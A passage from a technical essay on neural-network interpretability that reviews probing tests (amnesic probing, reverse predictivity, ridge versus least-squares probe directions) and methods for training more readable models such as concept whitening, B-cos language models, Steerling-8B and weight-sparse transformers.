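| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
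| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries were clearly decodable, but removing them did no harm. This shows that a property can be decodable at a layer without being needed there. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

A finding that BERT does not need a property applies only to the layer and task tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3. Removing phrase-boundary information had more effect in the middle layers than elsewhere. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers and carry it along afterwards. INLP removes only linear information, and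 later layers sometimes recovered part of what it had removed.

The large effects in the table need to be interpreted as carefully as the absent ones. For grammatical dependencies, INLP removed 738 directions, almost as many as BERT's activations have dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with INLP, so the INLP test couldn't establish that BERT used those two.

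They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE also uses the labels to choose what to remove, and it provably erases all linear information about the property. For dependencies, word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent with mean projection and to 86.8 per cent with LEACE. Removing the same number of random directions left word accuracy above 93 per cent. These results are good evidence that BERT uses dependency information, and they suggest that most of the fall to 7 per cent in the original experiment came from damage to other information. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the two methods reduced the dependency probe to the same accuracy but lowered word accuracy by very different amounts.

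### Why a random network passes the probe test

Control tasks address what the probe can learn by itself. Kutluozen and colleagues raise a similar concern about the network, because many quantities can also be linearly decoded from a wide enough network with random weights.

The argument resembles an opinion poll. Let ψ_ω(x) be a random function of the input x, where ω stands for its random weights. For a broad class of smooth targets z, there is a weighting β such that z is exactly an average over all the possible random functions:

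z(x) = E_ω[β(ω)·ψ_ω(x)]

A random network with d features contains only a sample of d such functions. A linear probe can give each of them its weight from β and take the average over the sample:

ẑ(x) = (1/d)·[β(ω₁)ψ_{ω₁}(x) + … + β(ω_d)ψ_{ω_d}(x)]

As in a poll, the sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K bounds the size of the features and R measures how complicated the target is in terms of them. To decode k targets with a total squared error below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

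d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ)

For example, with one target, K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 800 random features are enough, even if the network has learned nothing about the target.

The theorem does not show whether real networks are wide enough for this to matter. A target that depends on the input in a complicated way has a large R and may need far more features than any network has. In practice, one can check by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and comparing the scores.

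### Linear world models and how to test for them

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast a random network of this kind with what they call a linear world model. They consider data generated from known factors, such as the positions of objects in a scene. Let z̃ be the factors after rescaling, so that each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. A network f is a linear world model of these factors if

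f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + e(x)

where μ is a constant vector and the residual e is uncorrelated with the factors and small. "Small" means that its variance is at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. The activations are then nearly a linear image of the factors, with little else in them. This is the property called dominance above, for a whole set of factors at once.

They propose three tests for it. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the factors. An ordinary probe has a forward R², and the reverse version is

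R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev·z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f]‖²

where W_rev and μ are the best linear fit. It is the share of the total variance of the activations that the factors explain. In the opening example, the forward R² is 1 for p and for r, while the reverse R² is 0.98 for p and 0.01 for r. If an activation contains k factors and M other entries, all uncorrelated and with variance 1, the reverse R² is k/(k + M). With two factors and 98 other entries it is 0.02, although a probe recovers both factors exactly.

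A reverse R² of 1 is often impossible, because r independent factors can explain at most the share of variance captured by the first r principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

The spectral concentration test rescales those same r components to equal variance and measures how much of each is a linear function of the factors. It shows whether the factors lie along the main directions of the representation, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The remaining test, out-of-distribution generalisation, fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a different drawing style.

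Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove that there is one. Kutluozen and colleagues caution that a network can encode a factor faithfully along a curve and still score low. The score depends on how the researcher writes the factor down. In the weekday circle, for example, the day determines the activation completely, but the reverse R² is only 0.33 when we predict the activation from the day's number (0 to 6). It rises to 1 when we use the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

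Superposition is another reason for low scores. If a model stores thousands of features, most of them can account for only a small share of the variance, even if each has its own direction. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, we should therefore expect a low reverse R² for a single concept in a large language model.

### The effect of weight decay in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues tested how these scores behave when the true factors are known. They generated data from two factors, each between −1 and 1, by passing them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and used the results as input to a small MLP. They trained the network and a linear readout together to output the two factors. Some runs used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The table gives the results at a width of 1,024.

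| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

An ordinary probe can't distinguish these networks, and even the untrained one already had a forward R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100. With weight decay, two principal components accounted for 99.57 per cent of the variance, and the activations formed a flat image of the square the factors came from. The untrained network bent the square into a saddle, along directions that the probe did not use.

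The other two tests were less decisive at this width. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, and its score on factor values outside the probe's training range approached that of the trained networks.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the large weights needed to read a faint signal. If a factor has a standard deviation of 1 but the activations vary by only 0.1 along its direction, the readout needs a weight of 10. If they vary by 10, a weight of 0.1 is enough. A penalty on the readout weights therefore favours activations in which the factors account for a large share of the variance. This is plausible, but the weight decay applied to every weight in the network, so it may also have worked by shrinking the weights that produced irrelevant variation. Braun, Grant and Saxe also found, in an exact analysis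 of two-layer linear networks, that small weights tie activations to the task. In the simulation, the network was trained to output the factors themselves. Training a model to predict text or images creates no comparable pressure for most of its variance to go to factors that a researcher picks later.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene comes in an underwater and a Western style with the same layout, and the factors are the 12 coordinates that set the positions of the people and animals. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without human labels, with an untrained network of the same architecture.

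| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a fraction of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation between prediction and truth after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The probe reached an R² of 0.66 on an untrained network, so a probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The pretrained network scored higher, so random features alone can't explain the probe's success at this width. Pretraining helped most with the animals, which are small. Even in the pretrained model, the positions account for less than a third of the variance that they could. Five other pretrained vision transformers gave similar results.

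Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257). A developer who chose between these two by probe accuracy would pick the largest, in which the factors were less dominant. The largest model may represent more about each scene, so this isn't necessarily a defect.

On simpler images, untrained networks sometimes scored higher than pretrained ones. On dSprites, which shows single shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 and its untrained copy had 0.61. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. On 3D Shapes, a similar benchmark, the raw pixels scored 0.84. Two of the six comparisons on such benchmarks also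 reversed when the researchers encoded the factors differently. On photographs of celebrities, as on the cartoon scenes, pretrained models scored higher, reaching 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untrained ones.

How much dominance matters for interpretability is debatable. Someone who wants to monitor a single concept needs a direction that the network uses, which may account for very little of the variance. Dominance could still matter because the structure a probe ignores may govern what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that steering along directions from low-scoring representations will work on familiar inputs and degrade on new ones, but they haven't tested this.

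### How the fitting of a probe affects its direction

Even if a network uses a concept, an accurate probe may point in a direction that has almost no effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* traces this to how researchers fit the probe. Take the principal components of the activations as axes, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Ridge regression then sets the weight on each axis v separately:

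w_v = cov(v, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n)

Here f is the target, σ_f is its standard deviation, cov(v, f) is its covariance with the activations along v, σ_v² is the variance of the activations along v, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. An axis unrelated to the target still has a chance covariance with it of about σ_v·σ_f/√n. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v·√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

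Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the activations have two axes. The network uses one of them, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target. The other has a standard deviation of 0.01 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.0001 with the target.

| Penalty λ | Weight on the axis in use | Weight on the quiet axis | Angle between the probe and the axis in use |
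|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 79° |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3° |

Without a penalty, the probe's predictions come almost entirely from the axis in use, because the quiet axis varies too little to contribute much. But the probe's weight vector points mostly along the quiet axis. If a researcher copies one input's position along this vector into another input's activation, the copy transfers only about 4 per cent of the difference between the two inputs along the axis in use. With the penalty, it transfers nearly all of that difference.

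*Pretty Linear Liars* tested this in two models. One is a transformer with four layers, trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The target is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to those states. The other is Llama-2-7B, with prompts about when a named person was born. There the intervention copies the position along a direction v from a source person to a base person:

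Δh = (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

If v is right, the model's predicted decade of birth should change to the source person's. The penalty was chosen from about a dozen values by how well the intervention worked. For comparison, the study used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the results of interventions rather than on decoding.

| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the DAS direction or plane |
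|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the probe with the lowest decoding error was the worst one to use for intervention. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave the same error as not intervening. Testing the probe on new data reveals the problem only sometimes. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it hadn't seen, but in the small transformer its error on new sequences was still a tenth of the ridge probe's. Sampling noise can't fully explain the problem in the small transformer, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. *Pretty Linear Liars* leaves open where the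 remaining covariance comes from.

A stronger penalty reduces the intervention error only up to a point, after which the error rises again. Even the best ridge direction only halved the error in Llama-2-7B. The study also covers one language model and numerical targets, while most probes predict yes-or-no labels. Still, when changing activations along a probe's direction fails to change the model's answer as intended, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. *Pretty Linear Liars* tested birth years because earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answer, so the failure came from the probe. This is another reason for researchers to test a probe vector before they steer with it.

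### When a probe's direction is partly used

When a probe direction does affect behaviour, only part of it may matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

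Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the output. A comparison among the features that aligned best with the probe is more informative. Removing the top 16 changed 6.1 per cent of answers, but 17.6 per cent changed when the selection also took into account how active each feature was. A feature can point along the probe and still contribute little if it is seldom active, like the quiet axis in the regression example.

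In one test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true, and removing them did not correct its answers towards the truth.

High probe accuracy at a layer also does not show that intervening there will have a clear effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but intervening on the corresponding direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

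### What each test licenses

The right test depends on the claim. A claim that information is present needs a probe, new data and an untrained baseline. A claim about how the model organises its activations needs a test such as reverse predictivity, with the factors stated in advance. A claim about behaviour needs an intervention with random controls. None of these tests measures transparency directly.

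| Result | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is accurate on new data | A linear function can predict the concept from these activations, for similar inputs | The information may be there in nonlinear form, or under a different labelling |
| The probe is much worse on random labels | Memorising words doesn't explain all of its accuracy | The real concept may still be present, but a weaker probe is needed to show it |
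| The probe does better than on an untrained network | Training made the concept easier to decode | The network may still use the concept, which was already easy to decode |
| Reverse R² is close to its ceiling | The chosen factors account for most of the variance that they could | The factors may follow a curve, or have directions with little variance |
| The probe still works in a new setting | The direction is not specific to the original setting | Each setting may have its own direction |
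| Removing the concept does more harm than removing random directions, and restoring the labels repairs it | The network uses linear information about the concept at that layer, for that task | The network may use the concept at another layer, in nonlinear form or from a redundant copy |
| Moving along the direction changes the output by the predicted amount | The direction controls the concept's effect on the output, within the range tested | The network may use the concept along a different direction |

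## Training networks to have linear or simpler representations

A developer who wants a network with more readable structure can train for it, usually by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·S

The total loss is L_task + λS, where L_task measures how badly the network does its task, S measures how far its activations or weights are from the structure the developer wants, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on this penalty. For example, suppose a network's output depends on the XOR of two inputs with strength a, and the task loss is (a − 1)². A developer who wants fewer nonlinear interactions sets S = a². The total loss is then smallest at a = 1/(1 + λ).

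| λ | Strength a | Task loss | Penalty S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

λ works as an exchange rate. At each of these solutions, lowering S by a further small amount would raise the task loss by λ times that amount. A larger λ buys more structure at the expense of the task, and this holds in general if training finds the best weights for each λ. Let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂, and let L₁, S₁, L₂ and S₂ be the resulting task losses and penalties. Each solution is the best one for its own λ, so

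L₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁S₂ and L₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ ≤ S₁, and the first inequality then implies that L₂ ≥ L₁. In practice, a penalty can sometimes improve performance, because training rarely finds the best weights and performance on new data is not the same as training loss.

Some methods build the structure into the architecture, so that no choice of weights can violate it. This amounts to setting λ to infinity. In both cases the developer targets S, and achieving it does not by itself show that people understand the network better.

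### Concept whitening

In 2020 Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening for image classifiers. It replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with a layer that ties chosen axes to chosen concepts, such as "bed" or "aeroplane". The layer first whitens the activations, which means that it centres them and rescales them so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated:

h_white = W(h − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

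Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the layer is free to choose a rotation that suits the concepts. Given example images of each concept j, it looks for perpendicular axes q_j that make the sum over concepts of

average of q_j·h_white over the examples of concept j

as large as possible. Training alternates between ordinary steps on the classification task and updates to the rotation.

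The structure is exact, so there is no λ to set. Chen and colleagues reported about the same accuracy as ordinary networks on photographs of scenes. They measured interpretability by how well each axis ranked images of its concept above other images, how correlated the axes were, and how much accuracy fell when they shuffled an axis's values across images. They did not test whether people could predict what the network would do.

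Uncorrelated axes also fit some concepts badly, because many concepts are correlated in real images. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, the best pair of uncorrelated axes can have an average correlation of 0.97 with them. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.9, the best possible average is 0.85. When concepts are closely related, at least one axis must therefore differ from the concept it is named after.

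### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, changed the basic unit of a language model so that its explanations would be both exact and easier to read. The method comes from computer vision. An ordinary unit computes w·x + b. A B-cos unit drops b, fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 (written ŵ), and computes

ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary dot product. A larger B weakens the unit's response to inputs that don't point along its weights. For two inputs of length 1 whose cosines with ŵ are 0.9 and 0.3, the better match produces 3 times the output of the worse one when B = 1, about 5 times when B = 1.5, and about 16 times when B = 2.5. For the unit to respond strongly, training has to align its weights with patterns that matter for the task.

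The resulting network acts as a linear function for each individual input, so its score is exactly the sum of contributions from the tokens. Recent language models already have this property almost exactly, so the main novelty of B-cos is that training encourages the weights to align with their inputs.

Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models by removing all bias terms and the nonlinear function in the final classifier, replacing every linear layer with a B-cos layer, and fine-tuning on the task with B = 1.5. Accuracy fell by about 1 per cent on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1 to 89.9 per cent on IMDB film reviews. Twenty rounds of extra pretraining after the conversion raised the IMDB accuracy to 91.8 per cent, so part of the drop came from too little training.

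The main test of the explanations was comprehensiveness, which measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops when the tokens ranked most important by an explanation are removed. A higher score means that the model relied more on those tokens. The comparison methods were post hoc, meaning that they explain a model that was not trained to be explainable.

| Dataset | B-cos explanation | Best post hoc method on the B-cos model | Best post hoc method on ordinary BERT |
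|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 64.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews | 75.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Hate speech | 59.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average gap of 14.6 points between the first and last columns, but those columns differ in the model as well as the explanation. On the same B-cos model, the average gap is 8.7 points, which is still a clear improvement. They also joined texts from different classes and checked whether each class's explanation pointed to the right text. B-cos explanations did best on two datasets, but on film reviews a post hoc method on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher (71.3 against 70.3).

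Raising B improved the explanations only up to a point. On hate speech, accuracy peaked at about B = 1.25 and comprehensiveness at about 1.5. Beyond that, so few tokens received any credit that the ranking of the others became unreliable. Larger values of B also made the model rely more on misleading cues, although the explanations make such cues easier to spot. Of the test examples that contained the word "black", 49 per cent were labelled as hateful or offensive. Ordinary BERT predicted that 53 per cent of them were, while the B-cos model predicted 57 per cent at B = 1.5 and 74 per cent at B = 2.5.

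Five students with backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 predictions. On scales from 1 to 5, they scored how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it. B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than three post hoc methods on both. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are clear and plausible. Someone can find an explanation clear and still be unable to say what the model would do with a different text, and the study didn't test whether the students could.

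### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a "concept module" between the last transformer layer and the matrix that scores each token. The module splits the final activation h into three vectors:

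h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, such as "gradient descent" or a formal tone. The unknown part û is a similar sum over about three times as many concepts without names, which the model learns for itself. The remainder ε is whatever is left. Since the token scores are linear in h, the score of any token y also splits exactly into three:

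score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the vector for token y.

Exactness is easy to achieve here because ε absorbs any error. If h is (3, 1), the module could set k̂ to (100, 0) and û to (0, 50), and a remainder of (−97, −49) would make the equation true. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the split could be exact and still useless. The training losses have to make it informative:

L = L_LM + λ_c·L_concept + λ_r·L_rec + λ_i·L_indep

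L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64.

L_concept trains the known concepts to match labels. To get the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once, which is

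1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the model's probabilities for the concept at each masked token. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

L_rec is the squared difference between û and what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. It pushes ε towards zero. L_indep penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. Training also deletes parts of ε at random, so that the model can't depend on it. Early in training, the correct concepts often replace the predicted ones, partly to stop the concepts from carrying information beyond their labels.

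#### What the constraint cost

To measure how much the module worsens the loss at different scales, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of compute. The loss on new text fell as a power of compute. For models that predict the next token, the exponent was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For models trained like Steerling, it was −0.053 without and −0.072 with it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement with the module to the smallest models, which it handicaps most. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model of 10 million, but only 4 per cent in Steerling. The fits are reasonable evidence that the module's effect on the loss doesn't grow with scale, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is at 8 billion parameters. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that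 the best fit to the small models predicted.

Steerling scored lower on average than other developers' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6 per cent and six other models averaged 57.8. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4. The models also differ in their data and training objectives, so the gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone.

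Removing the remainder ε would have made the concepts account for every prediction by construction. Madsen and colleagues tried this on smaller models but kept ε because performance dropped too much without it.

#### How they measured interpretability

Madsen and colleagues report that four measures of interpretability improved with compute. The values for Steerling are from after its second stage of training.

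| Measure | Value | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | L_concept on new text |
| Independence loss | 1.55 | L_indep on new text |
| Concept contribution | 0.88 | Share of the absolute token scores that comes from k̂ and û |
| Alignment of known concepts | 3.77 out of 5 | A language model rates how well a concept's name fits the tokens that its vector promotes |

The first two are training losses and L_rec pushes up the third, so all three would be expected to improve with more training. Their values are also hard to interpret. The concept loss averages over about 33,700 concepts, but the labelling model assigned only about eight to each passage when Madsen and colleagues tested it. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,700 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

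Concept contribution has two weaknesses. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a value of 0.88 doesn't show how much of a prediction the named ones explain. It also uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the net score of 1 comes entirely from the remainder.

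Alignment is the most informative of the four, because the original losses don't directly train it. A score of 3.77 suggests that most concept vectors promote tokens related to their names. This is an advantage over directions found after training, which someone has to name. The paper's claim that the module "sidesteps superposition" seems too strong. The module removes the need to search for concept vectors, but the model has far more of them than dimensions, so they must overlap and interfere with each other.

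Steering was a harder test, and the model did poorly at first. After the main stage of training, Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors to the activations and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. About a third of less common concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. The output matrix used these vectors directly, but the layers below had never been trained with them added to their input.

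To remedy this, the developers trained the model for steering. In four short phases, they added concept vectors during training and rewarded the model both for activating the concept and for favouring words associated with it. The final scores were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. A direction could therefore be part of the computation that produces the output without being good for steering, so the developers had to optimise for steering separately.

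Madsen and colleagues also had people evaluate the concept library, but not the model. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of the passages that carried a given label, and judged that 55 per cent of the lists formed a recognisable concept. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well the library's names fitted such lists, giving them 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written. The names are sensible, but nobody used them to explain or predict what Steerling does, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The module describes only the final activation, and the layers that compute it are as opaque as those of any other transformer.

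### Making most weights zero

Researchers can also simplify the computation itself. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can trace them.

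Limiting the number of nonzero weights affects how a network stores concepts, though it doesn't require them to have directions. No axis of an ordinary residual stream is special, because adjusting the weights can undo any rotation of the activations. But the adjusted weights are usually less sparse. A neuron with weights (1, 0) reads one entry of the stream, but after a rotation of 45 degrees its weights are about (0.71, 0.71) and it reads two. The limit therefore favours representations in which concepts line up with the axes.

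Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by circuit size. They wrote simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string of text in a program. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping performance above a fixed level, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. In the quotation-mark task, they could follow the entire computation. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

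Of the attempts described here, this comes closest to transparency in the full sense, because the researchers explained a mechanism and tested their explanations by removing components. However, the number of connections is still only a proxy for transparency, and the tasks were very simple. The method also needs by far the most compute, with sparse models requiring roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability. This gap could be narrowed somewhat, since Gao and colleagues focused on making the method work rather than making it efficient. For a given number of nonzero weights, making the whole model larger improved the tradeoff between ability and circuit size. Nobody has yet kept the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

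### A regulariser that made layers less linear

Some evidence seems to point the other way, towards less linearity. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix could predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before. This is a different sense of "linear" from whether a concept has a direction. Their score is

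1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

where X and Y contain the centred activations of the two layers, each rescaled to a total squared size of 1. It is the same as the R² of a linear fit. Models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families scored about 0.99.

Much of the high linearity score comes from the residual stream, because each layer copies its input and adds only a small update, and copying is linear. If the update were completely nonlinear, so that no matrix could predict any of it, but its variance were only 1 per cent of the stream's, the score would still be 1/1.01, or 0.99. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the updates are almost linear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input and scored only the updates, linearity was considerably lower. It fell during pretraining and rose again during fine-tuning for particular tasks.

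They then trained models of 150 million and 650 million parameters with the penalty

λ · Σ (1 − cos(h_i, h_{i−1}))

where h_i is the activation after layer i. The penalty rewards successive layers for pointing in similar directions, so we might expect it to make the network more linear. It did the opposite, and performance improved.

| Model | SuperGLUE average (%) | Quality of stories (out of 10) |
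|---|---|---|
| 150 million, no penalty | 41.1 | 4.9 |
| 150 million, with penalty | 42.8 | 5.4 |
| 650 million, no penalty | 43.3 | 5.4 |
| 650 million, with penalty | 46.1 | 6.1 |

SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. GPT-4 graded the stories. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for more similar layers by making its updates more nonlinear, but they haven't tested this.

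The benchmark gains are weak evidence because the models were small, several scores were close to guessing, and performance on some tasks got worse. The experiment also doesn't show that lower linearity caused the gains, since the penalty changed other things too. The most relevant result comes from a task about choosing the right ending for a story. Linear probes worked better on the larger model's activations when it had been trained with the penalty, even though the maps between its layers had become less linear. This fits the XOR example, where a linear probe can read XOR only after a nonlinear step. A developer who penalised nonlinear maps between layers could end up with fewer linearly decodable concepts.

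### Guessing how the world divides into concepts

All of these methods require the developer to decide in advance what readable structure looks like, which may be a serious weakness. A network trained on real-world data will tend to form representations organised around regularities in the world, which the developer can't choose. If the developer's constraint doesn't match these regularities, the network will either perform badly or satisfy the constraint in a way that is no easier to understand.

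Decision trees illustrate the risk of choosing a simple form that doesn't match the problem. A single small tree is easy to read because it is a series of yes-or-no questions. But to get good performance, researchers had to combine hundreds of trees into "random forests", and people can't read off what a forest is doing, just as they can't with a neural network.

Even if a general idea such as sparsity is right, it may leave most of the design open. A developer has to decide whether to make weights or activations sparse, at which layers, by what measure and how strongly, usually with little evidence for any of these choices. If the trained network's internals are still hard to understand, the developer learns that something was wrong but not which choice to change. On this view, researchers should first study how trained networks and the world are organised, and then build that structure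 into new networks.

The results on sparsity are the best answer to the objection that a developer must get nearly everything right before seeing any benefit. Sparse autoencoders assume little more than that few features are active at once, yet their features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. Weight-sparse training adds the assumption that each feature interacts with few others, and computations that would otherwise involve many entangled autoencoder features then reduce to small circuits. Both assumptions are crude, but each helped, so researchers can add constraints one at a time and keep those that make the network clearer.

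I think this answer refutes the strong form of the objection, that guessing can't make progress at all. It is less convincing as a reason to expect that more constraints will lead to the right concepts. The constraint may produce smaller circuits on simple tasks because it suits those tasks, and still fit poorly elsewhere. A constraint that matched the structure of the problem should also narrow the search for good weights, which could reduce the compute needed for training. Needing 100 times as much compute or more therefore suggests a poor match, except for whatever part of the increase comes from inefficient software and hardware.

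Steerling guards against a wrong choice of concepts in two ways. It takes its named concepts from a large sample of text instead of a developer's list, and its unnamed concepts and remainder can hold what the named concepts don't cover. But the named concepts don't explain any part of a prediction that comes from the unnamed ones.

### Whether people understood the networks better

Researchers don't seem to have deliberately made a network's representations more linear and then tested whether people understood it better. People rated explanations in the B-cos study and names for groups of words in the Steerling study. Gao and colleagues explained mechanisms and checked their explanations, but they made the weights sparse and weren't trying to increase linearity. In the simulation where weight decay made known factors dominate the activations, researchers measured only the geometry.

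A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train pairs of networks that differ only in λ, give people the same time and tools with each, and ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs and the effects of specific changes to the activations. If both networks performed the task equally well and people predicted the more linear one better, that would be direct evidence that training for linearity helps people understand networks, which a probe score cannot provide.

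## How optimising a measure of interpretability can fail to improve interpretability

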